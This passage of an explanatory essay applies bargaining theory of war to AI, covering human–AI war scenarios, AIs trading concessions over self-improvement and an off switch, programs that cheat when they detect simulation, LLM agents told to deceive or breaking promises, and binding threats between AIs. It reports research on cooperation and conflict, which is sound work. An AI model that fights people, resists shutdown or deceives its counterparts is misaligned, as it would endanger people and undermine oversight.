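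Part of this dispute is about what counts as rational. Fearon agrees that analysts with the same facts may disagree because war is so complicated, but he calls this bounded rationality, meaning their minds can't fully handle the problem. On that view, smarter analysts would agree more. If Kirshner is right, they might not, because history contains too few similar wars to show which theory is correct. Other scholars think he exaggerates this uncertainty, and Kirshner (2024) writes in a reply to critics, *Classical Realism is not ‘Everything, Everywhere, All at Once’*, that he and the political scientist Stephen Krasner still disagree markedly about how important it is.

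Even theorists who assume perfect rationality disagree about whether optimism can cause war. A rational leader should treat a rival's willingness to fight as a sign that the rival is strong, and so become less confident. Some mathematical models therefore imply that rational countries would never fight just because both were optimistic. In *Mutual Optimism as a Rationalist Explanation of War*, Slantchev and Tarar (2009) argue that these models can't represent bargaining in a crisis, and that optimism can lead rational countries to war.

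### What real wars suggest

The 1904 war between Russia and Japan fits the private-information explanation fairly well. Russian leaders were almost certain they would win, while Japan's chief of staff thought Japan had an even chance if it attacked at once. The Japanese had better intelligence about Russian forces in the region, and they knew how much their own army had improved. They couldn't simply tell the Russians this, because the Russians would have had no reason to believe them, and explaining how Japan planned to win could have ruined the plan. But Fearon cites a historian who found that many Russians looked down on Japan's army, so prejudice may also have contributed to the war.

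If private information about military strength often caused wars, rational leaders should sometimes respond to a stubborn rival by lowering their estimate of their own chances of winning. Fearon knew of no clear case of this in any crisis, although leaders very often changed their minds about how willing a rival was to fight. He is best known for the alternative to the limited-minds view, but he conceded that bounded rationality might explain disagreements about military strength better than private information does.

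Private information is also a weak explanation for long wars, because fighting reveals how strong and determined each side is. Of the 78 wars between states from 1816 to 1985 that Powell cites, only 13 lasted three years or more. But of 123 civil wars that started between 1945 and 1999, 70 lasted at least five years and 39 lasted at least ten. After the first few years, the two sides usually understand each other well. A commitment problem could keep them fighting, for example if rebels who gave up their weapons couldn't trust the government to keep its promises.

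The Second World War also fits the private-information explanation poorly. If Britain's problem had been not knowing what Hitler wanted, learning more should have helped it find an offer he would accept. Powell points out that British leaders instead became less willing to make a deal as they learned more about him. Days before the war, the foreign secretary wrote that he saw no way of accommodating Hitler if Hitler really wanted land in the East. Bad judgment also played a part. Kirshner argues that Prime Minister Neville Chamberlain kept pursuing appeasement long after its failure should have been obvious.

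The historian A. J. P. Taylor claimed that every war between the great powers from 1848 to 1918 started as a preventive war, in which one side attacked to stop another from becoming too strong. Fearon thinks this motive is common but rarely enough by itself. German leaders in 1914 feared Russia's growing army, which made them more willing to risk war. But they also seem to have misjudged Russia, hoping at first that it would back down.

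Experts also disagree about more recent wars, such as the 2003 Iraq War. The political scientist David Lake, writing on the blog Duck of Minerva, emphasises that Iraq couldn't make credible commitments, but he thinks distorted beliefs on both sides mattered too. Debs and Monteiro, in *What Caused the Iraq War?*, put more weight on what the United States couldn't observe about Iraq's weapons. They argue that rational leaders could have fought this war, although they don't claim to explain everything about it.

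Statistics may never settle the question. Erik Gartzke argues in *War Is in the Error Term* that Fearon's conditions are necessary for war but not sufficient, because many crises have the same conditions and end peacefully. In the example where A demands 0.9, A cannot tell a determined B from a reluctant one until B fights. If an outside observer could tell them apart, A probably could too, and would have made a different demand. Gartzke compares explaining a particular war to explaining why a coin came up heads.

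### War between people and AI systems

These explanations don't depend on the two sides being countries, or even human. In *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?*, the philosopher Simon Goldstein applies them to AI systems that have goals in conflict with ours, can plan strategically and are about as powerful as people. Much weaker systems wouldn't be a serious threat, and much stronger ones would have little reason to bargain. He argues that war could break out between people and AIs that meet these conditions even if both sides acted rationally.

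People and AIs might disagree badly about who would win. They have no earlier wars with each other to learn from, and multiple-choice test scores are weak evidence of how an AI would do in a fight. Researchers also have limited insight into how AI systems reach their decisions. People who think of AIs as obedient tools might never consider bargaining with them at all. The two sides might also interpret the same evidence differently, as Kirshner's experts do. Very intelligent AIs might predict the outcome of a war accurately, but they couldn't easily convince people of it, because an AI that expected to lose would also claim it would win.

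Goldstein also expects AIs to keep getting more powerful, which puts people in the position of the declining country. People have little reason to trust an AI's promise to respect their interests if it could later break the promise safely. Greater intelligence therefore creates a commitment problem, and people might attack AIs early to stop them from becoming smarter. The danger is greatest if AI abilities improve in sudden jumps, or if AIs speed up their own development.

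Compromise can make this worse. If people let AIs improve themselves a little, the AIs become stronger in the next negotiation, and if the AIs accept an off switch, they become weaker. As with the Finnish islands, each concession changes what the other side can demand next.

Goldstein thinks a war could be hard to limit once it started. He describes a stag hunt in which each side gets 0.4 if both fight a limited war and 0.1 if both fight a total war. If only one side limits itself, it gets 0 and the other gets 0.3. Fighting a limited war is then better only if the chance that the other side will do the same is above 50%. Human enemies have sometimes kept wars limited by respecting focal points, which are obvious boundaries such as a coastline or the line between conventional and nuclear weapons. Many of these work because both sides have cities and civilians to protect, but AIs might have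 neither, and their data centres might be inside human cities. Greater intelligence seems most likely to help with this part of the problem, because both sides want to find the same limits.

Goldstein suggests measuring AI abilities more accurately, slowing their growth, and giving AIs political rights or even their own territory, perhaps in Antarctica. He also suggests giving them property rights so that they can trade with people and have more to lose from war. Trade may be a weak safeguard if AIs are about to become much more powerful, since in Fearon's model having more to lose from war does little to prevent an attack when power is shifting quickly. Slowing the growth of AI abilities would address the shift directly, but somebody would have to enforce the limit.

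Countries could face the same problem with each other well before any war with AIs. Suppose one country is about to build superintelligent AI, meaning AI far more capable than any person, and could then defeat every other country. It could promise to share the benefits, but nobody could hold it to the promise afterwards. A rival with an even chance of winning now and no chance later might therefore attack first. If everything in dispute is again worth 10, fighting now is worth 5 minus the cost of the war. Peace is worth at most 1, the value of this year's output, because the rival can't count on receiving anything after that. It attacks unless the war would cost it more than 4.

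The losses from a nuclear war would probably be far greater than that, which might keep the peace. A government that expected no retaliation, though, could think it would lose much less by sabotaging the other country's data centres. Private information adds to the danger, because satellites can photograph a data centre but can't show how good the AI inside it is. Letting rivals inspect each other's AI projects could prevent an attack based on exaggerated fears, but it could also prompt an attack if inspectors found a project closer to success than expected.

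## The view that verification and binding promises matter more than intelligence

Arms inspectors can count missiles, but they can't check whether a leader's promise is sincere. AI systems might be able to allow something close to such a check by letting a rival read their code, test a copy of them or help to rebuild them. On the third view, this is the main reason to expect advanced AIs to coordinate well. They would still face the payoffs of the cap game if they had to play it, but they could use these checks to turn it into a different game.

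### Merging into one agent

Dai (2008), in *trade or merge?*, began with two companies that want to work together. If they trade, they have to haggle, enforce their contracts and lose some deals because of private information. If they merge, they avoid some of these problems but have to manage people who pursue their own interests. Two AIs might avoid both sets of problems by building a third AI whose goal is a weighted average of theirs and giving it everything they own and know. They would have to check this successor only once, while building it, which Dai thought would be much easier than proving what code an existing AI is running.

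Merging could have solved the problem of the rising and declining countries. Both preferred a deal that gave the declining country 77% of the output every year, but the rising country would later have broken it. If the countries were AIs, they could hand the territory and their weapons to a successor built to keep giving the declining country its 77%, so nobody would be able to break the deal.

The AIs must choose the successor's goal carefully, though. Suppose each AI's goal is to get as much land as possible. If the successor gives one AI's goal a weight of 51%, it will give that AI all the land, because each acre adds more to the weighted total there than it would if given to another AI. A successor that follows an agreed treaty avoids this, but the AIs still have to bargain over the terms. Each has a reason to exaggerate how well it would do without a merger, so private information can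 still hinder agreement.

Dai suggested that a whole society of AIs might merge into one. Minds that can't merge but can rewrite themselves could all adopt the same combined goal, with a trusted third party to verify the change. This process might stop when only two groups were left, because no third party would remain.

By 2019, Dai was arguing that enforcement is usually a bigger obstacle for people than bargaining. Besides the waste in large companies, Dai pointed to academia, where an agreement to reward people for publishing papers is easy to enforce, but one to reward work on the most important problems is hard to enforce. In another example, country A has a 90% chance of winning a war against country B that would cost each side $1 trillion. The countries could save the $2 trillion by rolling a ten-sided die instead. But if A lost the roll, it could attack anyway, so B's chance of being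 conquered would rise from 90% to 99%.

These examples don't show that enforcement is usually the bigger problem. In the eBay and used-car negotiations, many traders never agreed on a price, so better enforcement would have saved few of those sales.

Critics also objected that advanced AIs may not have explicit utility functions (formulas that score every outcome), and that their goals might instead be encoded somewhere in a neural network. Dai replied that the argument doesn't depend on explicit formulas. AIs might find the parts of their networks that encode their goals and build a successor that combines them, and AIs that couldn't do this might lose out to those that could. More generally, AI designers can explore many more kinds of minds than biological evolution did. Dai thinks some of these must coordinate much better than people do, and that competition will favour them.

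One reader doubted the last step, because in nature an organism often does best by benefiting from others' cooperation without contributing. Dai answered that the argument is about cooperation that some mechanism makes mutual. The case for the third view therefore depends on whether AIs can build such mechanisms.

### Programs that read each other

Bill and Rose can cooperate without a merger if each sends a computer program to play the cap game for them, and each program can read the other's code before it moves. In 2004, the computer scientist Moshe Tennenholtz showed that a very simple program is enough. It gives the cap if the other program's code is identical to its own, and otherwise keeps it.

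If both send this program, each gets 2. If Rose sends any other program, Bill's program keeps his cap and Rose gets at most 1. Neither gains by switching, so cooperation is an equilibrium even though they play only once and no court enforces it. Economists and computer scientists call this a program equilibrium. In the original game, Rose could keep her cap without affecting Bill's choice, but now changing her program changes what his program does.

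Matching code is fragile, because an extra space in one program would make both keep their caps. A program by Caspar Oesterheld avoids this problem. With a small probability it gives its cap, and otherwise it simulates the other program playing against it and copies that program's choice. Two copies of this program simulate each other in a chain, which ends after about 20 steps on average if the small probability is 5%. The last program in the chain gives, the one before it copies that, and so on back to the start. A program that always keeps its cap would average only 1.10 against this one, compared with the 2 it could get by cooperating.

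A program could also search for a mathematical proof that the other program will give, and give only if it finds one. Andrew Critch and colleagues showed that two copies of such a program cooperate if they can search through long enough proofs, even though each seems to be waiting for a proof about the other. This follows from a version of Löb's theorem in logic. Roughly, if a system can prove that a statement would be true if it were provable, it can prove the statement. Here the statement is that both programs give. If it had a short enough proof, both programs would find the proof and give, which would make the statement true. So, by the theorem, such a proof exists, and both programs find it and give.

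All these programs rely on each side seeing the other's exact code. Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues (2026), in *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory*, studied what happens when players see less. If each player can swap its program for one that acts differently but looks the same to the other side, the game becomes an ordinary prisoner's dilemma again. Testing the other program doesn't help if that program can distinguish a test from the real game.

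Duclaux and colleagues also simulated populations drawn from eight programs, varying how much information the programs received about their opponents. In one set of simulations, a program cooperated only if it assigned at least 80% probability to facing an opponent it was meant to cooperate with. When the information removed 47% of the uncertainty about the opponent's identity, both players defected in every equilibrium. At 48%, full cooperation became an equilibrium, and every simulated population reached it. Programs that required certainty needed complete transparency. The sharp threshold depends on an assumption about an unsolved problem in logic, but full cooperation appeared at high transparency either way.

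Even with full transparency, always keeping their caps is still an equilibrium for Rose and Bill. If Bill sends a program that ignores Rose's code and keeps his cap, Rose can do no better than to keep hers.

### Why silence can be bad news

In the cap game, Bill and Rose know each other's payoffs. If they didn't, they would need verifiable disclosure, which means revealing private information in a form the other party can check. The economists Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom showed in 1981 that the option alone can lead people to reveal all their private information.

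Suppose used phones are worth $100, $140, $180 or $220, all equally common, and only the owner knows a phone's value. Owners can prove the value with a free test that nobody can fake. If nobody showed a result, buyers would pay the average, $160, so owners of $180 and $220 phones would show theirs. Buyers would then expect a phone without a result to be worth only $120, so owners of $140 phones would show theirs too. In the end, only the $100 phones are sold without a result, and buyers know it. Economists call this process unraveling.

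Unraveling can also prevent a war. In the earlier example, A couldn't tell whether B was determined or reluctant to fight, and risked war by demanding 90% of the territory. If a determined B could prove its resolve, A would demand only 60% from it, and would know that B was reluctant if it offered no proof. But a determined B gets 0.4 whether it fights or accepts the lower demand, so it would refuse even a slightly burdensome inspection unless A promised something in return.

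Unraveling fails if disclosure costs too much. If the phone test costs $50, the owner of a $140 phone would be left with only $90, less than the price of the worst phone. Unraveling also fails if buyers aren't sure that an owner could have run the test. If half the owners of each kind of phone can't run it, buyers would pay about $147 for a phone without a result, and the owners of $140 phones would keep quiet.

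The most serious problem is that disclosure can reveal too much. *Commitment Games with Conditional Information Disclosure* (DiGiovanni and Clifton, 2023) describes a country with a strong army and a weak point in one of two places. Its rival wouldn't risk a sneak attack on a guess, because the loss from attacking the wrong place would be greater than the gain from attacking the right one. Inspectors could confirm that the army is strong, which would prevent a war, but they would also find the weak point. The strong country therefore refuses to let them in, and the two countries go to war.

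### Disclosure with conditions

The strong country would accept the inspection if its rival first made a binding promise not to exploit what it learned. DiGiovanni and Clifton proved that such promises can, in principle, remove the losses caused by private information.

In their model, each agent chooses a device that decides what to reveal and what to do. Both decisions can depend on the devices that the other agents have chosen. The proposed device works as follows:

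- It reveals its owner's private information only to agents that use the agreed device.
- If everyone uses that device, it carries out the agreed deal, which can depend on what everyone has revealed.
- If one agent uses a different device, the others share their information with each other, hide it from that agent and punish it.

Let *x*(*t*) be what an agent with private information *t* expects from the deal. Let *m*(*t*) be the most it could expect under the punishment, which the others carry out without knowing *t*. If

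*x*(*t*) ≥ *m*(*t*)

for every agent and every possible *t*, nobody gains by switching to another device. The deal is therefore an equilibrium. This covers every efficient deal that meets the condition.

The Myerson–Satterthwaite theorem does not apply to this result because traders can only reveal their real values or stay silent, so nobody has to pay them to be honest. The agreed devices could set the price halfway between the two real values and block trades with anyone who used a different device. In the uniform case, the traders would then get the full $40 of possible gains, compared with $33.75 under the best procedure without verification.

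The assumptions are demanding. Agents must be able to prove their private information, read one another's devices and bind themselves to what the devices do. They must also start with the same probabilities about one another's private information and trust the same source of random numbers. They don't need a mediator or a court. DiGiovanni and Clifton write that no current human institution or AI system has the transparency and ability to commit that the result requires.

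They also extend Oesterheld's idea of programs that simulate each other to show how computer programs could do this without matching each other's code exactly. An agent can gain a little by cheating, because the programs sometimes cooperate unconditionally. If they do so with a probability of 1% at each step, the gain is at most about 2% of the highest payoff in the game. But a program must be unable to detect when another program is simulating it, or it could cooperate in the simulation and cheat in the real game.

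### Secrets in a sealed box

An agent that shows a rival its code may reveal its private information before the rival has promised anything. DiGiovanni and Clifton suggest that AIs could put copies of themselves in a secure box. The copies would inspect each other and report back only what the AIs had agreed to share. If a copy tried to send out anything else, the box would delete its contents.

A similar device could help inventors, who often have to reveal an idea to sell it but can't take it back if the buyer refuses to pay. The economist Kenneth Arrow described this problem. *NDAI Agreements* (Stephenson, Miller and colleagues, 2025) illustrates it with John Harrison, who built a clock that let sailors work out their longitude, then spent decades trying to collect the promised reward.

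The proposed solution uses a trusted execution environment, a protected part of a computer that runs programs even the computer's owner can't see into. Inside it, the inventor's AI agent describes the invention to the investor's agent, and the two bargain. The system releases the invention and the payment together if they agree, and deletes everything if they don't.

Stephenson and colleagues analyse this arrangement mathematically. Suppose an invention is worth $1 million with the investor's help and $200,000 without it. Without protection, the inventor reveals nothing and gets $200,000. With protection, the inventor reveals everything and the two split the extra $800,000 equally, so the inventor gets $600,000 and the investor gets $400,000.

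The agents don't have to be very accurate for this to work. On a scale where the most valuable possible invention is worth 1, the investor still gains on average if the agent's payment errors are no larger than 0.4. Capping how much the agent can spend raises this limit to 0.6. In the model, the errors don't depend on how complex the invention is, although agents might make worse mistakes with more complex ones.

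The hardware is a bigger worry, because a valuable enough secret gives someone a reason to break in. Stephenson and colleagues suggest splitting the secret among several hardware providers, who could steal it only if they all cheated. If each has a 10% chance of leaving evidence, and getting caught would cost each provider $1 million, their formula implies that five providers could protect a secret worth up to about $3.5 million, and ten up to about $18.7 million. An inventor with a more valuable idea would reveal only part of it.

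Schlegel and Sun (2025), in *Conditional Recall*, treat the sealed box as a way for an agent to promise to forget. An AI could send in a copy of itself to look at a secret, and the copy would disappear afterwards. Schlegel and Sun imagine generals who inspect each other's bases, negotiate the result of the war and then forget any weaknesses they saw, which would solve the strong country's problem. They also list several ways researchers have extracted secrets from such hardware, such as by timing how it uses memory.

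People have tried to settle wars without fighting them in full. Schlegel and Sun mention the Battle of the 300 Champions, in which two Greek states each sent 300 soldiers to fight in place of their whole armies. According to Herodotus, both sides then claimed victory and the armies fought anyway.

A promise to forget can also make one side richer without making trade more efficient. In another of their examples, a customer visits the same shop on two days. The most the customer would pay for an item is the same both days and is equally likely to be any amount from $0 to $100. A seller who remembers the customer charges $30 on the first day, then $60 on the second if the customer bought and $30 if not. Some customers refuse the first offer to avoid the higher price, and the seller earns $45 on average. A seller who forgets charges $50 both days and earns $50 on average. But if the items cost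 the seller nothing, forgetting reduces the average total gain from trade from $77.50 to $75, and the customer's share from $32.50 to $25.

### AI agents with and without contracts

*Commitment To Cooperation With Self-Negotiated Contracts* tested whether enforcement helps AI agents cooperate. Two copies of the same language model played a game on a small board of red and blue squares. One player had red chips and the other had blue chips, and each move used up a chip matching the colour of the square entered. Each player got 20 points for reaching the goal and 5 for every chip left over. They could promise to provide chips for some of each other's moves, but nothing made them keep their promises.

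The researchers tried this with six models, including GPT-4.1 and the small model Claude Haiku 4.5. On average, players failed to pay for 32% of the moves they had promised to cover, sometimes because they had run out of chips. The rate ranged from 1% for Claude Haiku 4.5 to 94% for a small model from Alibaba's Qwen family.

In other games, the players could first negotiate a binding contract. One kind turned their agreement into computer code that automatically transferred the chips. Another kept the agreement in ordinary language, and a separate AI judge decided whether it covered each move. Code contracts raised the players' combined score from 77% to 89% of the maximum. On boards where each player needed the other's help, the share of games in which both reached the goal was:

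| Type of agreement | Both reached the goal |
|---|---|
| Promises only | 61% |
| Contract in ordinary language | 46% |
| Contract in code | 79% |

This is good evidence for the third view, because the models were equally intelligent with and without the contracts. But how a contract is written clearly matters too. Players with ordinary-language contracts relied on them too much and proposed fewer than half as many further deals. Each player needed help with two squares, but both kinds of contract covered an average of only 1.3 per player, so players still had to make other deals. Better planners would presumably have written more complete contracts, so greater intelligence could also have helped.

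Contracts didn't always help both players. On boards where one player could reach the goal alone, code contracts raised the weaker player's score by 68% but made no significant difference to the stronger player's. If the stronger player had been smarter, it might have asked for something in return or refused to sign.

### Why transparency may not be enough

A modern AI system is much harder to read than a few lines of code. Its behaviour comes from billions of numbers in a neural network, and people don't fully understand how those numbers produce it. DiGiovanni and Clifton note that separately trained AIs may not understand each other's commitments unless their developers plan for it. An AI would also have to prove that the code it showed was the code that controlled it.

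Cryptography can help with the second problem. Sun, Stephenson and colleagues (2023) reported in *Cooperative AI via Decentralized Commitment Devices* that existing methods could prove that a neural network had run as claimed. Generating the proof made a network about the size of GPT-2, a small 2019 language model, take 10 to 20 times as long to run. But such a proof shows only which network produced an answer, so the other side still has to work out what that network will do next.

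People also have some advantages over software in making promises. One critic of Dai's argument pointed out that people have bodies, which makes it hard for them to hide from the government after breaking an agreement. An AI that can copy itself anywhere might escape punishment more easily. Merging reduces this problem by removing the need for later punishment, but each side would still have to be sure that the other hadn't kept a hidden copy or held back resources.

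Clifton also warns that early AIs might be able to start a destructive conflict before they can inspect each other or design trustworthy successors. Even if they could build more transparent successors, a rival might gain a decisive advantage before they finished. Some information may also be too complicated to disclose. For example, the only way to learn how willing a very complex AI civilisation is to fight might be to run simulations of it that take a lot of resources.

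Clifton also argues that a small improvement in credibility could make things worse, because it helps agents make threats as well as promises. Suppose a blackmailer threatens to destroy something worth $100 to the victim unless the victim pays $40. Carrying out the threat would cost the blackmailer $20, so nobody would believe it and the blackmailer doesn't make it. Now suppose the blackmailer can make the threat binding, but can't tell which victims have firmly decided never to pay. If 30% have, the blackmailer expects to gain 0.7 × $40 − 0.3 × $20 = $22 from each threat. The blackmailer therefore makes threats and has to carry out 30% of them, at a total cost to the two sides of $120 each time.

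If victims could prove in advance that they would never pay, the blackmailer would leave them alone. Full transparency on both sides might therefore prevent the damage that one-sided credibility causes. Even then, agents could bind themselves to demands that turn out to be incompatible.

### How much intelligence the tools need

Some of these tools take almost no intelligence to use once somebody has built them. Tennenholtz's program only has to check whether two pieces of code are identical. Such software helps because others can inspect and copy it, and greater intelligence could make an AI harder to read. A simple program that others can read might therefore cooperate more reliably than a brilliant AI that nobody understands.

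Reading unfamiliar code takes more skill, and in one test better reasoning made this kind of verification more reliable. In *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games*, Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner (2025) gave language models 239 programs written to play a repeated prisoner's dilemma and asked the models to predict whether each program would cooperate for ten rounds with a partner that always cooperated. The best model was right 88% of the time. One weaker model was right 40% of the time when it answered immediately and 80% when it reasoned step by step first.

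But being able to read each other's code didn't always lead to cooperation. In the same study, AI agents wrote programs to play for them and could read the opponent's previous program before writing the next. The researchers told some agents to avoid deception, others to deceive when it benefited them, and the rest only to maximise their own score. They then used the results to model which types would spread. In the repeated prisoner's dilemma, either the honest or the deceptive agents could take over. In a more complicated coin-collecting game, the agents that cared only about their score displaced both other types.

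People already use simpler versions of these tools, including contracts, escrow and non-disclosure agreements. They also use smart contracts, which are blockchain programs that carry out an agreement automatically. Smart contracts have weaknesses, however. Sun and colleagues describe how the operators who set the order of blockchain transactions can see other people's trades and profit by inserting their own just before them. They also mention an attack on one such system that caused a $20 million loss.

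People could also use many of the newer tools by sending software to negotiate for them. Two human inventors, for example, could send AI agents into a sealed box. But the box can verify only what somebody can put inside it, such as a design, a bank balance or a program. The lowest price the phone's owner would accept exists only in the owner's head, so the buyer's agent can't check it. An AI trading for itself might be able to open to inspection the part of its own network that sets its lowest price, if it or anyone else could find that part.

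## What still goes wrong between agents who can reason and commit perfectly

An agent that can bind itself to a fair deal can also bind itself to a greedy demand. Clifton argues that no amount of credibility or disclosure removes this danger, because agents will sometimes have to commit before they know what others have committed to.

### Demands that can't both be met

Suppose two AI agents have to divide 100 units of computing power, and each binds itself to a demand before seeing the other's. If the demands add up to 100 or less, each agent gets what it demanded, and otherwise both get nothing.

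Each agent thinks there is an 80% chance that the other will accept 30 and a 20% chance that it will insist on 50. An agent that demands 50 is certain to get it. If it demands 70, it gets 70 when the other accepts 30 and nothing when the other insists on 50, averaging 0.8 × 70 = 56. Demanding more than 70 would get it nothing. So both agents demand 70 and get nothing, when they could have had 50 each.

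Each agent chose correctly given its beliefs, and the commitments worked as intended. If either agent could have backed down, it would have taken 30 instead of nothing.

Smarter agents might not hold these beliefs. The two agents are in identical positions, yet each expects the other to be much more timid than itself. An agent that realised its rival was reasoning the same way would drop that expectation, and both might then settle on 50 as the obvious choice.

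But giving up a false belief doesn't always show an agent what to believe instead. Any two demands that add up to exactly 100 form an equilibrium, whether 50 and 50 or 99 and 1. Agents can clash even when their beliefs are accurate. Suppose each demands 30 with probability 3/7 and 70 with probability 4/7, and both know this. Demanding 30 always succeeds, while demanding 70 succeeds 3/7 of the time and so also brings 30 on average. No other demand does better, so this is an equilibrium. Yet both agents demand 70 in 16/49 of cases, or about a third.

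In tests on AI models, more thinking has had mixed effects on the quality of their beliefs. *Zero-Shot Coordination among LLM Agents* (2026) paired models that had no chance to agree on a convention first. With more reasoning, the smaller models Grok 4.1 Fast and GPT-5 Mini did worse, and they more often invented a convention and assumed that their partner would follow it. More reasoning helped three frontier models in a game called Cat & Dog, where it raised Claude Opus 5's rate of revealing information to its partner from 0% to 74%.

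Letting agents read each other's code, as in a program equilibrium, doesn't fully solve the problem either. Each agent still has to choose its program without knowing which one the other will choose, and each program may accept only a deal that the other rejects.

### The race to commit first

If one agent binds itself to 70 and the other finds out in time, the other does best to take 30. Each therefore wants to commit first. In a game of Chicken, the first driver to throw away the steering wheel wins, but if both throw it away at the same moment, they crash. *The Commitment Races problem* (Kokotajlo, 2019) describes this danger for agents that choose actions purely for their expected consequences. Such agents will threaten anyone who might give in, and will themselves give in to a credible threat unless they care enough about their reputation.

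Which agent moves first depends on what each knows when it commits, not on when it commits. An agent that learns of its rival's demand for 70 before choosing its own will take 30, so it can lose 40 units by studying its rival too soon. Each agent therefore gains by committing while it still knows little about the world or the others, even though the group would do better if they all learned more first.

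Kokotajlo argues that even a very intelligent AI might be bound by disastrous commitments, because it might have made them early in its development, before it was wise enough to choose them well. People rarely carry out ruinous threats today, but they also can't bind themselves for life just by deciding to. An AI might be able to do so by changing its own code, and it might care less about its reputation. Kokotajlo isn't certain that commitment races are a big problem, and doesn't claim that disastrous commitments are the default outcome.

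One possible defence is to commit before predicting a rival's behaviour. *Commitment Races are a technical problem ASI can easily solve* (2025) argued that this would let superintelligent AIs resist pressure from each other. Within days, its author reported a potentially fatal flaw in the argument, but still thinks the proposal might stop a small overlap between two demands from escalating into a disaster.

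As with the blackmailer, an agent could deter threats by proving that it never gives in, but this works only on rivals who haven't yet committed. A rival may already have bound itself to carry out a threat because it expected most agents to give in. That commitment could have been sensible at the time, but the rival can't undo it.

### Different ideas of fairness

Agents might try to commit only to fair demands instead of greedy ones. An even split looks fair when both agents are in the same position, but in other cases reasonable fairness rules give different splits.

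Suppose two AIs have to divide 90 data centres. The first could use all of them, but the second could use only 45. The mathematician John Nash proposed a rule that maximises the product of the two sides' gains, which gives each AI 45. The Kalai–Smorodinsky rule gives both sides the same fraction of the most they could use, so the first AI gets 60 and the second gets 30, two-thirds of each one's maximum. If each AI commits to the rule that favours it, their demands total 105 data centres, more than the 90 available.

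Kokotajlo imagines two AIs that bind themselves early on to punish bullies. One considers it bullying to demand more than Nash's bargaining rule allows, while the other uses the Kalai–Smorodinsky rule. They meet many years later and end up locked into all-out war.

Center on Long-Term Risk's *Coordination challenges for preventing AI conflict* argues that even a superintelligent Kennedy and a superintelligent Khrushchev might have failed to resolve the Cuban Missile Crisis. Two agents in a dispute could first try to agree on a fairness rule, but each rule favours one of them, so they would have to bargain over the rule. If they disagreed about how to do that, they would face the same problem again.

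Ideas of fairness vary among people. In the ultimatum game, one person proposes how to divide some money, and both get nothing if the other refuses. The Center on Long-Term Risk cites research in which the average offer among Western university students was usually between 42% and 48%. Across 15 small-scale societies, average offers ranged from 25% to 57%. Separately developed AIs might likewise pick up different standards of fairness.

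Some AIs might discuss which rule has the best justification and accept the answer even if it left them worse off. The Center on Long-Term Risk considers this possible but doesn't think training is guaranteed to produce such AIs. It suggests that today's developers may find agreement easier, because they can't tell which rule would favour them. Advanced AIs could predict this much better, so they would have more to disagree about.

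Clifton also points to an idea from Yudkowsky for agents with different standards of fairness. In one version, an agent rejects demands it considers unfair just often enough to make them unprofitable. Suppose the agent thinks 50 units each is fair, and its rival demands 60. The agent accepts with a probability slightly below 5/6, so the rival can expect slightly less than 50. A greedy rival would do better to ask for 50. A rival that sincerely thinks it deserves 60 still gets a deal most of the time, but about one in six of these negotiations fails even though both sides want to be fair.

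### Making a clash less costly

Agents might at least plan for the clashes they can't avoid. Clifton suggests layers of conditional commitments, in which agents whose first demands are incompatible move to a second bargaining process, and then to a third if necessary.

Suppose both agents agree on a backup rule that gives them 50 each if their demands add up to more than 100. Each then loses nothing by demanding 70, because it gets 70 if the other demands 30 or less, and 50 otherwise. Both are likely to demand 70, and the backup rule decides the result. This works well if they agree on the rule, but they could also make incompatible commitments about which rule to use.

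Safe Pareto improvements are meant to limit the damage without requiring agents to agree on what is fair. A Pareto improvement leaves nobody worse off and at least one party better off. It is safe if this holds however the agents would have bargained. According to the Center on Long-Term Risk's *Surrogate goals and safe Pareto improvements*, Oesterheld proposed a forerunner, surrogate goals, in 2016. An AI with a surrogate goal might treat a threat to simulate clouds as seriously as a threat against something its owner values. A blackmailer could then threaten to simulate clouds instead, and carrying out the threat would do no harm.

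The improvement must not make agents bolder. If a crash in Chicken simply became less painful, drivers would have more reason to go straight. Sauerberg and Oesterheld (2026), in *Expanding and Evaluating the Applicability of Safe Pareto Improvements*, show how to avoid this by changing all the payoffs together:

| | Original payoffs | Payoffs under the agreement |
|---|---|---|
| Both go straight | −9, −9 | −2, −2 |
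| First goes straight, second swerves | 5, 1 | 5, 3 |
| First swerves, second goes straight | 1, 5 | 3, 5 |
| Both swerve | 3, 3 | 4, 4 |

The second driver can also concede, which always gives the first driver 8 and the second 0. The second driver would never do this on their own, because swerving always gives them a higher payoff. But conceding produces the largest total payoff, which the drivers can share by paying each other.

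Under the agreement, each driver secretly writes down "straight" or "swerve." If the first writes "straight" and the second writes "swerve," the second concedes and receives a payment of 3, so the first ends up with 5 and the second with 3. If both write "straight," they draw lots, with a 5/12 chance that they crash and a 7/12 chance that both swerve, which gives each −2 on average.

Under the agreement, every payoff is half the old one plus 2.5, so the drivers face the same choice as before. Going straight is still better only if the chance that the other driver will swerve is above 5/6. Two overconfident drivers will therefore still both go straight, but each will lose 2 instead of 9.

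Without the option to concede, every outcome except a crash has a total payoff of 6, so the drivers have no extra gain to share. Sauerberg and Oesterheld suggest that the drivers could agree never to crash, but to pay an outsider 24 if both write "straight." That would leave them with a total of 6 − 24 = −18, the same as a crash. If the outsider thinks that each driver will write "straight" with probability 1/6, the promise is worth 24 × 1/36, or 2/3. The drivers sell it at that price and share the money, which they keep whatever happens. If the outsider's estimate is right, their average total rises from 5 1/3 to 6, the most this game allows. The outsider must have no way to influence what they write.

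Agents have to make such agreements before the clash, and an agent that has already committed unconditionally can't join one. Agents may also disagree about which of several safe improvements to adopt. In simulations of randomly generated games, Sauerberg and Oesterheld found that safe improvements were available more often when payments were allowed, but choosing between them tended to be harder.

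In *Safe Pareto Improvements for Expected Utility Maximizers in Program Games*, DiGiovanni, Clifton and Macé (2024) propose programs that renegotiate. The programs first work out what they would have done without renegotiating. If the result would be wasteful, they switch to one that is better for both. Under certain assumptions, this leaves no agent worse off than if it had given in to the other's demand, so two agents who both demanded 70 would get at least 30 each. But this guarantee could tempt agents to demand more in the first place, so others may refuse to renegotiate with an agent unless they can tell that it hasn't raised its demands.

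### When perfect reasoning prevents cooperation

In *The Electronic Mail Game*, Rubinstein (1989) described a situation in which perfect reasoners do worse than people who think less deeply. In Tomasz Strzalecki's version, two generals want to attack an enemy that is equally likely to be weak or strong. If the enemy is weak and both attack, each gets a payoff of 1. A general who attacks alone, or attacks a strong enemy, gets −2. A general who holds back always gets 0.

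Only the first general learns whether the enemy is weak. If it is, the first general's computer emails the second's, which automatically sends a confirmation. The first computer then confirms the confirmation, and so on. Each message has a small probability *e* of being lost, and a lost message ends the exchange. Each general sees only how many messages their own computer has sent, then decides whether to attack.

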